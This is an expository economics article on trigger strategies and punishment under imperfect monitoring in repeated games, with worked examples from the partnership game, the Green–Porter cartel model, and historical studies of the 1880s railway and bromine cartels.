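# Trigger strategies and probabilistic punishment under noisy monitoring

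## Repeated games, noisy signals and triggers

A trigger strategy is a rule for repeated dealings in which a party cooperates until a specified signal appears, then punishes, either for a set time or for ever. Economists use such rules to explain how parties can keep an agreement that no court or contract enforces. The standard case is firms in a cartel, but the same reasoning covers business partners, neighbours who insure one another informally, and governments tempted to break a promise. The theory is fairly simple when every party can see what the others do, but often none of them can. A partner who sees disappointing results has to guess whether idleness caused them. A firm whose sales fall cannot be sure that a rival cheated, because sales also fall for innocent reasons. Noisy monitoring, which economists call "imperfect monitoring", means observing others' conduct only through signals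 that are sometimes wrong.

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the few large sellers in an industry would like to fix prices together, and asked why they so often fail. His answer was that their agreements are hard to enforce. A member who secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one who honours it, so the others must find out who is cutting, which Stigler treated as a problem in the theory of information. Direct testimony is unreliable because the price-cutter protests his innocence or blames a disobedient subordinate, and buyers make up low offers to see whether other sellers will match them. The other members must therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, which exists because a seller who cuts prices gets business he would otherwise not have had.

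*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), published with a reprint of the article, compares a cartel member to someone playing a friendly game with a die. The player should lose about 15 of 50 rounds by chance, but loses 20. That could be bad luck, but if the player keeps losing at the same rate, up to 400 of 1,000 rounds, at some point the player will decide that the die is unfair and leave the game.

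### The partnership game

Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, teaches the subject with a game between two partners. In each period, each partner decides whether to work (cooperate) or shirk (defect) without seeing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is the first partner's payoff.

| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects |
|---|---|---|
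| **First party cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First party defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects). Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 1 and the partner loses 3. If the two meet only once, both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the single game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

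Repetition helps because the partner can make tomorrow's treatment depend on today's conduct. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 now if it comes next period and 1.62 if it comes the period after. A party may discount because it is impatient or because the relationship may end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is read as a discount on payoffs or as the probability that the game goes on for another round. On the second reading, δ = 0.9 describes a relationship that lasts ten periods on average.

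It matters that nobody knows which period will be the last. If both partners knew, they would both defect in it, because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Their conduct in the period before could then not affect anything later, so they would defect in that period too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one.

Payoffs over a whole relationship are easiest to compare as averages per period. Economists add up the discounted payoffs and multiply by 1 − δ:

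average payoff = (1 − δ) × (u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is the payoff in the first period, u₂ in the second, and so on. The factor 1 − δ, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes, puts the repeated game on the same scale as the payoff table. A party that earns 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2, whatever δ is. One that earns 3 once and 0 ever after has an average of 3(1 − δ), which is 0.3 when δ = 0.9.

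The same sum, which is the value of the relationship today, equals (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times w. Here w is the continuation value, the average payoff that a party expects from the next period onward. Repetition affects incentives through the second term. Defection raises today's payoff, and a partner can deter it only by making w lower afterwards.

### Grim trigger under perfect observation

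The harshest arrangement of this kind is grim trigger, the trigger strategy whose punishment never ends. Each partner cooperates as long as both have always cooperated, and after any defection both defect for ever. Suppose for now that each sees exactly what the other does. A party that complies gets 2 in every period. A party that defects gets 3 today and 0 from then on. Compliance is at least as good when

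2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 0,

that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. A party with δ = 0.9 compares 2 with 0.3 and complies. One with δ = 0.25 compares 2 with 2.25 and takes the money.

A threat also has to be believable. If punishing hurt the punisher more than ignoring the defection, the partner could defect and expect to go unpunished. Game theorists therefore require that the strategies be an equilibrium from every point the game might reach, including points reached only after someone has deviated from them. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once both partners expect each other to defect for ever, a partner who cooperates in some period gets −1 instead of 0 and does not change future play.

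The punishment need not last for ever. Suppose both partners defect for T periods after a defection and then start again. The defector gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each of the T periods, so the threat works if

1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

This requires δ ≥ 1/2 with one period of punishment and δ of at least about 0.37 with two. Lengthening the punishment further lowers the requirement towards 1/3, the threshold under grim trigger. A longer punishment can therefore keep less patient parties cooperating, though most of the reduction in the required δ comes from the first few periods.

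None of this shows that partners will cooperate, because always defecting, whatever has happened, is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. James Friedman proved in 1971, in a theorem that Manea presents, that if an outcome gives every party more than some equilibrium of the single game does, sufficiently patient parties can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

Under perfect observation, both partners comply, so neither ever carries out the punishment. A harsher punishment therefore doesn't lower the payoffs they expect, and they have no reason to prefer one period of punishment to an eternity of it.

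### What the parties can see

Economists classify repeated games by what the parties learn about one another's actions. With perfect monitoring, every party sees every action. Posted prices come close to this. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) describes a service through which the large Australian petrol retailers shared the prices at each of their stations. Most subscribers uploaded their prices every 15 minutes, and each could see everything the others had sent. A cheaper substitute was the price spotter, perhaps a taxi driver, who phoned in the prices on rivals' signs. Spotters are less reliable because a station can cut its price after they have gone home. Stigler's example of a market where cheating cannot be hidden was government purchasing by sealed bids, because officials open the bids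 in public and read out each bidder's name and price.

With public monitoring, the parties do not see one another's actions, but they all see the same signal, which outsiders may not see. The usual example is a market price. Several firms each decide how much to produce, then all observe the market-clearing price, which depends on their combined output and on random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand was low. Edward Green and Robert Porter based their 1984 model of cartels on this arrangement.

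With private monitoring, each party sees its own signal. In Stigler's cartel, for example, each firm sets its price and then sees only its own sales, which depend on everyone's prices and on luck. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, point out that a firm with low sales may suspect a secret price cut while the others, whose sales held up, suspect nothing. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists another application, trade in goods of uncertain quality, where only the buyer finds out how the purchase turned out.

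### False alarms and detection

In the simplest case, both partners see the same signal at the end of each period, and it is either good or bad. Two probabilities describe how good the signal is. The false-alarm rate α is the probability of a bad signal when both partners cooperated, and the detection rate β is the probability of a bad signal when only one defected. The signal is informative because β is larger than α. A bad signal is even more likely if both defect, but that probability matters less because the threat has to deter one partner from defecting while the other cooperates.

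Textbooks often use the probability of a good signal instead. Wolitzky writes p for this probability when both players cooperate and q when one defects, so p = 1 − α and q = 1 − β. The difference p − q, which appears often in textbook formulas, equals β − α. A perfect signal has α = 0 and β = 1.

Stigler's article gives an early example of a false-alarm rate, though it doesn't use the term. He supposed that a firm becomes suspicious when its loss of regular customers and one particular rival's gain of them are both at least one standard deviation above normal. He put the chance of this happening when nobody is cutting prices at about 10 per cent, so α for that rival is about 0.1. The rule also allows some cheating to go undetected. With five sellers, 100 buyers and a 95 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, a price-cutter could take extra business worth about 4.3 per cent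 of average sales from each rival before that rival became suspicious.

The detection rate depends partly on how many customers the defector offers a lower price. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one price cut, a seller who gives the cut to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. He therefore expected cartel members to keep charging small shopkeepers the agreed price while secretly giving discounts to large chains.

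A party's earnings do not reveal whether its partner defected, even though the table gives a cooperating party −1 if the partner defected and 2 if it cooperated. Wolitzky explains that these are expected payoffs. What a party actually receives in a period depends only on its own action and the signal, so its earnings add no information to the signal. Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, and a cooperating party receives 2.5 when the signal is good and −2.5 when it is bad. Its average payoff is 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2 if the partner cooperated and 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 2.5 = −1 if the partner defected. These averages match the table, but the party can receive −2.5 in either case.

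### Errors of observation and errors of execution

A well-meaning partner can produce a bad signal in two ways. In an error of observation, the partner cooperates but appears to defect. In an error of execution, the partner means to cooperate but defects. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a study of cooperation through reputation, gives lack of resources as one cause of execution errors. The study also considers the opposite error of observation, in which bystanders mistake a defection for cooperation, as they may well do when defectors have every reason to disguise their acts. Such mistakes lower β, while cooperative acts that look like defections raise α.

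Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, built errors of execution into a laboratory game. Their software reversed each intended move with a fixed probability, one in eight in the main treatments. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. Although players observed actual moves without error, a partner's defection was a noisy signal of intent to defect, with a false-alarm rate of 1/8 and a detection rate of 7/8.

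An error of observation leaves nobody exploited, but after an error of execution one party has taken 3 and left the other with −1. At an error rate of one in eight, errors of execution lower the average payoff of two partners who always intend to cooperate in the partnership game from 2 to 1.75 per period. A player who slipped usually knows it and can try to make amends, but one whose cooperative act looked bad on a partner's private signal may not know that there is anything to explain.

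### Three places where chance comes in

"They punish half the time" can describe quite different arrangements. In the first, the randomness comes from noise in the signal. The partners punish after every bad signal, and bad signals arrive in half of all periods. Nobody chose those odds directly, but they depend on which measuring instrument was chosen.

The partners may instead add chance deliberately, by holding a lottery after a bad signal to decide whether to start punishing. Theorists model this as public randomisation, in which all parties see the same random number in each period. Manea draws this number uniformly from between 0 and 1. The partners could agree to punish whenever the signal is bad and the number is below 0.5. Because both see the number, both switch to defection in the same period or neither does.

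In private mixing, each player tosses its own coin and keeps the result secret. If two players respond to a bad signal this way, both punish a quarter of the time, neither punishes a quarter of the time, and exactly one punishes half the time. When only one punishes, it earns 3 and the other gets −1. The player who cooperated cannot tell whether its partner was following the coin toss or simply betraying it.

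Private coins also give the partners different evidence when the signal is public. Suppose each chose its last move by tossing a fair coin, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7 as before and a 0.9 chance of a bad signal if both defect. After a bad signal, a partner that cooperated should put the probability that the other defected at 0.7/(0.1 + 0.7), or about 88 per cent. A partner that defected should put it at only 0.9/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 56 per cent, because its own defection could already explain the bad signal.

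## Why parties who complied are punished: the Green–Porter price war

Noise lowers the parties' payoffs because they sometimes have to carry out threats that they would never have to carry out under perfect observation. Suppose the two partners in the partnership game have a discount factor of 0.9 and see a public signal with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7. They agree that after any bad signal both will defect for two periods and then cooperate again. Each punishment lowers a partner's present value by about 2.9. Shirking raises the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.7, an expected loss of about 1.75 for a gain of 1, so both partners work. But one cooperative period in ten still ends with a bad signal. The partners therefore spend about a sixth of their time punishing each other, although neither has ever shirked, and each expects an average payoff of 1.71 instead of 2.

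Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found this pattern in a model of a cartel. They showed that an industry's prices can collapse suddenly and then recover sharply even when the cartel is stable and every member keeps to the agreement. Economists had usually attributed such episodes to a cartel breaking down and forming again, or to established firms fighting off a newcomer. The result mattered for policy because some people had argued that governments need not act against collusion in industries with recurring price wars, on the grounds that the market was already defeating it.

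### A cartel that sees only the price

Several firms make an identical product, and in each period each firm decides how much to produce. The price they receive is

p = θ × D(X),

where X is their total output, D(X) falls as X rises, and θ is a random shock to demand. The shock averages 1 and does not depend on earlier shocks. A firm knows its own output and sees the price, but it sees neither θ nor what its rivals produced.

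If the firms met only once, each would produce whatever earned it the most given the others' output. This outcome, which economists call Cournot competition, is the Nash equilibrium of the single game, so it corresponds to mutual defection in the partnership game. The firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but each would then gain by producing a little more than its share.

To hold output down, the firms agree on a trigger price. They start by restricting output and continue as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger. Once the price falls below it, they all switch to Cournot output for T − 1 periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then restrict output again. T is the number of periods from the low price to the return of collusion. Green and Porter assumed that the firms had agreed on this rule explicitly, because they thought firms were unlikely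 to arrive at something so complex without talking.

Green and Porter did not expect many industries to fit the model. Conditions must be stable enough for firms to know what to expect of one another. Output must be the only thing they can vary, because firms that could divide the market by region might punish a suspect in its own territory, whereas flooding a common market punishes every firm, including those that do the flooding. All the firms must also see the same price to know whether a price war is under way. Finally, the price must be an imperfect guide to conduct, which rules out industries where officials read out sealed bids, as in Stigler's example, or where firms have accurate and current figures for one another's market shares.

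### What keeps a firm from overproducing

Consider one firm, and suppose that all the others comply and produce w between them. Let r be the amount that this firm produces in normal periods, g(r) its expected profit in such a period, and d its expected profit in a period of price war. The price falls below the trigger p̄ whenever θ is smaller than p̄/D(r + w). If F gives the probability that θ is below any particular value, the chance of starting a price war is

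φ(r) = F(p̄/D(r + w)).

This chance rises with r because extra output lowers the price, so a smaller fall in demand can push the price below the trigger. At the firm's agreed output, y, the chance φ(y) is the false-alarm rate α, and for any r larger than y, φ(r) is the detection rate β for a violation of that size.

The firm's total discounted profit, V(r), satisfies

V(r) = g(r) + [1 − φ(r)] × δV(r) + φ(r) × [(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)d + δᵀV(r)].

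It earns g(r) today. If the price holds up, the firm is in the same position next period. If the price falls below the trigger, the firm earns d in each of the next T − 1 periods and then returns to where it started. Solving for V(r) gives

V(r) = d/(1 − δ) + (g(r) − d)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)φ(r)).

The first term is what the firm would earn if everyone competed forever, and the second is what the cartel adds. Producing more than y increases the second term by raising g(r), but also reduces it by raising φ(r).

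For y to be the firm's best choice, these effects must cancel out when it makes a small change in output. Green and Porter's condition, rearranged, is

g′(y) = φ′(y) × L, where L = (δ − δᵀ) × (V(y) − d/(1 − δ)).

The left side is the extra profit the firm would make today by producing slightly more. On the right, φ′(y) is the resulting increase in the probability of a price war, and L is the firm's loss from a price war, which is the cartel's extra profits for T − 1 periods. The condition must hold for every firm at once. It rules out gains from small changes in output, but a full proof must also rule out gains from large ones.

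If the firms ignore low prices, T = 1. There is then no price war, so L is zero and the condition becomes g′(y) = 0. Each firm must be producing the amount that earns it the most today, so all of them produce Cournot output and gain nothing from the cartel.

Even when they threaten a price war, the firms may be unable to hold output down to the monopoly level. Green and Porter cite a result of Porter's that a cartel would not want to hold output that low if it chose the trigger price and T to maximize its overall profit. It would accept less profit in normal periods so that it needed fewer or shorter price wars.

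Green and Porter's paper includes an example with weekly prices. In any normal week the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, so normal conduct lasts 40 weeks on average. With T set at 11, each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore fight about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars, even though in the model none of them has cheated.

### Why the firms cannot excuse a low price

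The price can fall below the trigger even though every firm complied. If the firms excused low prices, each would gain by overproducing, so they have to respond to low prices with a price war. Because the threat of a price war keeps every firm to its agreed output, the firms all know that every price war punishes firms that complied.

Whether compliance can lead to a bad signal depends on the noise. If demand never fell more than 20 per cent below its average, a price lower than such a fall could cause would prove that some firm had overproduced. The firms could then punish only when the price fell that low, provided that this rule caught small violations often enough to deter them. In the partnership game, if the signal had α = 0 and β = 0.7, the partners could keep their two-period threat and never carry it out.

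The claim that excuses invite cheating assumes that the price is the only evidence and that future profit is the only reason to comply. A party with a conscience might comply even if low prices were excused. If an audit could show that demand had fallen, the firms could excuse the low price without helping cheats, who could not count on passing the audit. Without such evidence, a cheat can use any excuse a complier can, because both point to the same low price.

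The firms do not necessarily have to punish every bad signal, or punish it for long. They could let some pass if they punished the rest severely enough. In the partnership game, defecting for one period after each bad signal is not quite enough to deter shirking, because a shirker gains 1 and loses only 0.99 on average from the punishment. Two periods are more than enough, so the partners could punish somewhat less than that and still deter shirking.

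The case for punishing firms that complied depends on conduct being hidden. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico studied cartels whose members instead hide their costs from one another. They found that in many such settings, if the firms are patient enough, the best scheme that treats them all alike is a single rigid price with no price wars.

Surprisingly, every firm knows that the punished firms complied with the agreement. In Green and Porter's model, no firm has private information about its own profits, so its rivals can work out how much it will choose to produce. Because they are already certain that nobody will violate the agreement, they attribute a low price to weak demand rather than to cheating.

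Real parties are seldom certain that the other side complied. Suppose each partner in the partnership game defects in 5 per cent of the periods in which it should cooperate, perhaps through errors of execution. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, a partner that cooperated and then sees a bad signal should raise its estimate of the probability that the other defected from 5 to about 27 per cent. It has some grounds for suspicion, but if it punishes, it will still be punishing a complier nearly three times out of four.

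### Why they go through with it

In the model, firms can punish rivals they know to be innocent without wanting to punish anyone. Once the price falls below the trigger, each firm expects the others to raise output, and its own best reply is to do the same. A firm that held back would sell less at a price its rivals had driven down. Grim trigger is credible in the partnership game for the same reason. The low price is a shared cue to switch temporarily from one equilibrium to another, and it would work just as well if everyone knew that bad weather had caused it.

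The model leaves open why the firms do not agree to skip the price war. Each firm loses L in the war, so they could all be better off if they met and called it off. If they expected to do so after every low price, though, the threat would be empty and each would overproduce from the start. Green and Porter's answer explains why the firms would not want a general practice of excusing low prices, but not what stops them from excusing the latest one and promising to be strict next time. *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein 1996) observes that theorists have had trouble deciding what to assume about such renegotiation.

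### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their conditions quite well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of three to five railways that carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal, because Congress had not yet passed the Interstate Commerce Act or the Sherman Act, and it openly set freight rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Railways needed such an arrangement, according to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, because laying track is expensive but carrying goods over it is cheap. When competition pushed rates down to the cost of carrying the goods, railways could not recover the cost of the track, and many went bankrupt.

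Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for switches between collusion and competition in weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He estimated two equations together. One related the amount of grain carried to the freight rate, the month, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which competed with the railways. The other related the freight rate to costs, to the entry and exit of railways, and to whether the cartel was colluding that week. The trade press had reported when members were cheating, but Porter did not find those reports very reliable, so he estimated from the rates and tonnages whether the cartel was colluding each week.

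Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation*, set out the statistical method, which suits cases where a researcher has only an error-prone record of the regime each observation belongs to. Both this paper and Porter's found that the railways had switched regimes. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in rates and tonnage, and Lee and Porter found that rates fell significantly when cooperation stopped.

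The size of the fall depends on how one identifies the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, re-estimated Porter's model on the same 328 weeks. When they identified price wars by his method, rates were about 87 per cent higher in collusive weeks than in price wars, other things equal. When they used the press reports, the difference was about 45 per cent.

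Higher rates need not mean that the railways came close to acting as a monopoly. In slides for an MIT OpenCourseWare course, Glenn Ellison discusses an index of conduct that is 0 when price equals marginal cost and 1 under joint monopoly. If rates fell to marginal cost during price wars, Porter's estimates put the index at 0.336 in the cooperative phase, about the level under Cournot competition. This fits the theory poorly, because in Green and Porter's model firms produce Cournot output as the punishment. Ellison's own estimates imply that customers were more sensitive to the freight rate than Porter had found, and raise the index to 0.85.

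A cartel may also switch between high and low prices without using the low ones as a punishment. Porter had not shown that price wars ran for unbroken stretches of weeks or that they followed suspicious changes in demand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested for both. He let the probability of collusion in the following week depend on whether the railways were colluding in the current one and on events that might have triggered a price war. He used traffic figures for individual railways to build four indicators of cheating, which identified weeks when one railway had an unusually large or small share. Mariuzzo and Walsh report that he found little evidence that any of the four triggered price wars, and that the wars followed unexpected shocks to demand instead. Ellison himself wrote that his estimates gave "some support" to Green and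 Porter's theory.

The rival theory in his test came from Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, who in 1986 offered an explanation of price wars that involves no noise. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) explains that a rise in current demand makes it more tempting to undercut the cartel. If all payoffs in the partnership game double for one period and everyone knows it, a partner that shirks gains 2 instead of 1, but the future cooperation it stands to lose is worth no more than before. Under grim trigger, the partners then need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep cooperating, compared with 1/3 in ordinary periods. A cartel can reduce the temptation by lowering its own price during the boom. Outsiders then see prices fall when demand is strong, even though there has been no bad signal and no firm is punishing another.

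Green and Porter predict that price wars follow bad news that the firms cannot fully explain. Rotemberg and Saloner predict that prices fall when demand is visibly high, especially if the firms expect it to be weaker later. Ellison found little evidence that regular rises and falls in demand affected the railways' rates or started their price wars.

Mariuzzo and Walsh retested the two explanations with data that Porter and Ellison had not used. They used an 1893 Senate report to identify the weeks in which the cartel kept to the grain rate that the railways were trying to maintain. By this measure the cartel was stable in 251 of the 328 weeks, close to the 246 they obtained with Porter's method and well above the 203 in the press reports. Porter's decision to distrust the press therefore looks sound. They also compared New York grain prices with the prices forecast in the futures market,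 to separate unexpected changes from expected ones.

When the New York price exceeded the forecast by one standard deviation, the probability of instability rose by about 3 percentage points in the following week and by about 15 in the long run. Unusual market shares had no clear effect, and neither did the number of weeks until the lakes opened or since they had opened. Foreseeable demand did affect prices while the cartel was stable. For the same amount of grain, the railways charged a higher markup at the start of a long rise in demand than at the start of a long decline.

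Mariuzzo and Walsh count this as evidence for Green and Porter, but the surprise they found was an unexpected boom, while the trigger in the model is an unexpectedly low price. They argue that each railway saw grain prices jump in New York without getting the extra business and revenue that should have followed, and could not be sure what the others had charged or carried. A railway in that position might well suspect its rivals. The regression does not measure suspicion, however, and an unexpected boom also makes undercutting more profitable, much as Rotemberg and Saloner describe.

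The railways also had better evidence of cheating than the firms in Green and Porter's model, which see only a common price and cannot tell who might have caused it to fall. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, an earlier version of their study, report that every member knew each week how much each railway had carried and how far this was from its allotted tonnage. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed the figures. A railway could still offer secret discounts, but if it won much traffic with them, the published figures would have shown it. Ellison's results suggest that the railways did not base their price wars on this evidence.

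Other researchers explain the price wars without any scheme of punishment. *The JEC Revisited* links them to the railways' heavy debts, arguing that firms in debt are less likely to sustain a cartel. It cites the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel never broke down. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the cartel lowered its rate in the weeks before the lakes opened and brought cheaper competition, and that new railways and unexpected changes in demand also played a part.

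### Punishment or collapse

Prices alone may not show whether a cartel was punishing its members or had collapsed, because a cartel that punishes for ten weeks and then resumes cooperating can leave the same price record as one that falls apart and forms again ten weeks later. Levenstein therefore studied a cartel whose members left behind letters, contracts and internal memoranda. Between 1885 and 1914, American and German bromine producers fixed prices and divided up the world market, cooperating about 80 per cent of the time. She used the documents to work out what caused each of their six price wars.

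| Price war | How it began | Main cause | Weeks | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Germans cut prices to force American firms out of Europe | Bargaining | 22 | 6% |
| 1888 | Germans believed that American firms were exporting to Europe | Monitoring | 12 | 4% |
| 1891–92 | The pool's contracts expired and members disputed new terms | Bargaining | 82 | 39% |
| 1902 | Dow Chemical signed with distributors outside the pool | Monitoring | 6 | 43% |
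| 1903 | Dow raised its price and the pool's distributors refused to follow | Bargaining | 21 | None |
| 1905–08 | Germans retaliated against Dow's entry into Europe | Bargaining | 201 | 57% |

The price wars of 1888 and 1902 come closest to Green and Porter's account. In 1888 the Germans saw American bromides arriving in Europe and concluded that the Americans had broken their promise to stay out. But customers of the American firms may have resold the goods, and the trade paper tried and failed to find out who had started the quarrel. In 1902 the pool's two established distributors took Dow's new contracts as a sign that it would undercut them. Levenstein found that neither side seems to have intended to break the agreement or cut the price in either case, so complying firms punished one another over a misread signal.

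These two episodes differ from the model in other ways. The punishers believed that their rivals had cheated or were about to, while the firms in Green and Porter's model know that nobody has. The producers also didn't wait a fixed number of weeks, but ended each price war after exchanging letters to reassure one another. Such renegotiation should make the threat of punishment ineffective, yet the producers still cooperated afterwards. A few weeks of low prices may have been enough to deter cheating, or the letters themselves may have helped sustain cooperation, since Levenstein found that the firms valued a reputation for keeping their word.

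She describes price wars over monitoring as short and mild. Both of these were short, but the second was hardly mild, since the price fell by 43 per cent. Even then, it stopped falling at 25 cents a pound, above the roughly 21 cents she calculated for Cournot competition among the twelve original American producers.

The longest price wars were about the terms of the agreement. In 1905 the Germans offered bromides in New York at half the going price. Dow had been secretly exporting to Europe after agreeing not to, and was winning customers there. Dow stockpiled part of its output instead of selling cheaply at home, expanded its sales in Europe, and three years later obtained better terms than before. Levenstein thinks monitoring problems prolonged the fight but did not cause it. Each side wanted a larger share in the next agreement.

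How a price war starts and ends can suggest its cause. A Green–Porter punishment phase starts with an ambiguous signal and ends with a return to the old terms. When firms fight over terms, one of them usually breaks the agreement openly so that the others notice, and they then agree on new terms. When an agreement collapses, some members really have been cheating in secret, and later attempts to cooperate do not last. Levenstein's examples of collapse are the American tin plate and newsprint makers before the mergers of the 1890s. These firms were so indebted that immediate sales mattered more to them than high prices later. After the mergers, she finds something closer to a punishment phase. When the new International Paper Company's sales fell below a critical level, as in 1905, it cut its price sharply, and high prices soon returned.

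By these tests the railway cartel is hard to classify. Its commissioner, Albert Fink, called it a "house of cards", and it faced repeated cheating and demands from newcomers. Levenstein thinks its price wars may have been collapses of the kind Stigler had in mind. At least one was a dispute over terms. The Chicago and Grand Trunk cut its rates sharply to protest its share of the livestock traffic, and the dispute ended when arbitrators sided with it. The statistical studies establish that the railways moved between high and low rates, and they give some support to the idea that surprises triggered the moves. It is much less certain whether the low rates deterred cheating.

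The evidence that threats worked is better for bromine. In 1896 Midland Chemical, which later became part of Dow, could produce over 350,000 pounds of bromine a year and wanted to leave the arrangement that limited it to 200,000. The pool's distributors threatened to put the roughly 800,000 pounds they had in storage on the market. Midland's treasurer warned that the firm would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken", and it signed for five more years at the same limit. The case shows that fear of a price war kept a firm in the arrangement. It does not show that noise made price wars necessary, because Midland would have left openly and the distributors could not have missed it.

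The bromine producers also found cheaper ways than price wars to deal with doubt about violations. The 1908 agreement between Dow and the Germans provided for price wars, but they fought none between then and the First World War. When bromides turned up on the wrong continent, the firms had chemists analyse them to identify the maker. They also paid an agent to report on producers along the Ohio River. They then settled violations with payments between the firms.

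Levenstein and Suslow found the same preference when they reviewed studies of many cartels. Successful cartels set up joint sales agencies or have members report regularly to one another or to an outsider, rather than relying on punishment after the event, because monitoring costs them less than price wars. Cheating and poor monitoring sometimes end a cartel, but new competitors and disputes over terms do so more often. The cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average, although many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Levenstein and Suslow warn that the samples are not random. Prosecutors chose some of the cases, and nobody knows how closely the cartels they caught resemble those that escaped.

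## How likely and how harsh punishment should be

Grim trigger does no harm under perfect observation, but under noise a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. If the probability of a false alarm is α = 0.1 per period, this happens after ten periods on average, even if both players always comply.

Let V be the average payoff that each partner expects from grim trigger. A partner gets 2 today. With probability 1 − α the signal is good and the partner is in the same position next period; otherwise it gets 0 from then on. So

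V = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(1 − α)V, which gives V = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δα).

As δ approaches 1, the numerator goes to 0 while the denominator goes to α, so V goes to 0. A very patient partner cares mostly about the distant future, and under grim trigger the distant future is almost all defection. With α = 0.1 and a lower detection rate than before, β = 0.5, grim trigger yields about 0.69 at δ = 0.95 and only 0.18 at δ = 0.99.

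The threat of punishment is far stronger than it needs to be to deter shirking. At δ = 0.95, a partner that shirks gains 1 today but loses 5.2 on average because punishment becomes more likely. The partners could give up most of that deterrence and still comply.

### Punishing by lottery

One remedy, Wolitzky's "tolerant grim trigger", keeps the permanent punishment but makes it rare. After a bad signal, both partners defect for ever with probability ρ, the punishment probability, and otherwise carry on as if the signal had been good. A public randomisation decides the outcome, so they either both start defecting or both carry on.

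Let v be the average payoff under this scheme. A partner that complies sets off the punishment with probability αρ, so

v = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(1 − αρ)v.

A partner that shirks once gets 3 today but sets off the punishment with probability βρ, and expects (1 − δ) × 3 + δ(1 − βρ)v. Compliance is at least as good when

δρ(β − α)v ≥ 1 − δ.

The left side is the future payoff a shirker expects to lose. The right side is the gain of 1 from shirking, multiplied by 1 − δ, the weight of today's payoff in the average.

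Every punishment that actually happens in equilibrium falls on partners who complied, so they want the smallest ρ that still deters. At that ρ the two sides are equal, and δρv = (1 − δ)/(β − α). Substituting this into the equation for v and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 2 − α/(β − α),

and putting this v back into the equality gives

ρ = (1 − δ)/[δ(2β − 3α)].

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the payoff v is 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75, whether δ is 0.95 or 0.99. At δ = 0.95, the partners need to punish a bad signal with probability ρ of about 0.075. Since only one cooperative period in ten ends with a bad signal, they start a punishment about once in 133 periods. At δ = 0.99, they need a ρ of about 0.014 and start a punishment about once in 693 periods.

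The formula for ρ is valid only when it gives a value of at most 1, which requires δ(1 + 2β − 3α) ≥ 1. In the example, δ must be at least about 0.59. Less patient partners would shirk even if every bad signal led to permanent defection. At exactly this threshold, ρ equals 1, so the best lottery is grim trigger, which also yields 1.75. Grim trigger is therefore the right punishment for partners who are barely patient enough to cooperate, but it becomes steadily worse as they become more patient.

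Wolitzky shows in his lectures that the lottery gives the highest payoff of any symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both partners take the same action after every history.

### Why patience does not help

Even very patient partners do not get close to 2. As δ rises, a smaller risk of losing the future is enough to keep them honest, so ρ falls, but they lose more each time the lottery triggers punishment.

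Shirking raises the probability of a bad signal by β − α, which is 0.4 here. To cancel a gain of 1, the punishment after a bad signal must therefore make a partner lose 1/0.4 = 2.5 on average, measured in units of today's payoff. Partners who comply still see a bad signal in one period out of ten, so they lose an average of 0.25 per period, which reduces their payoff from 2 to 1.75. The discount factor doesn't enter this calculation.

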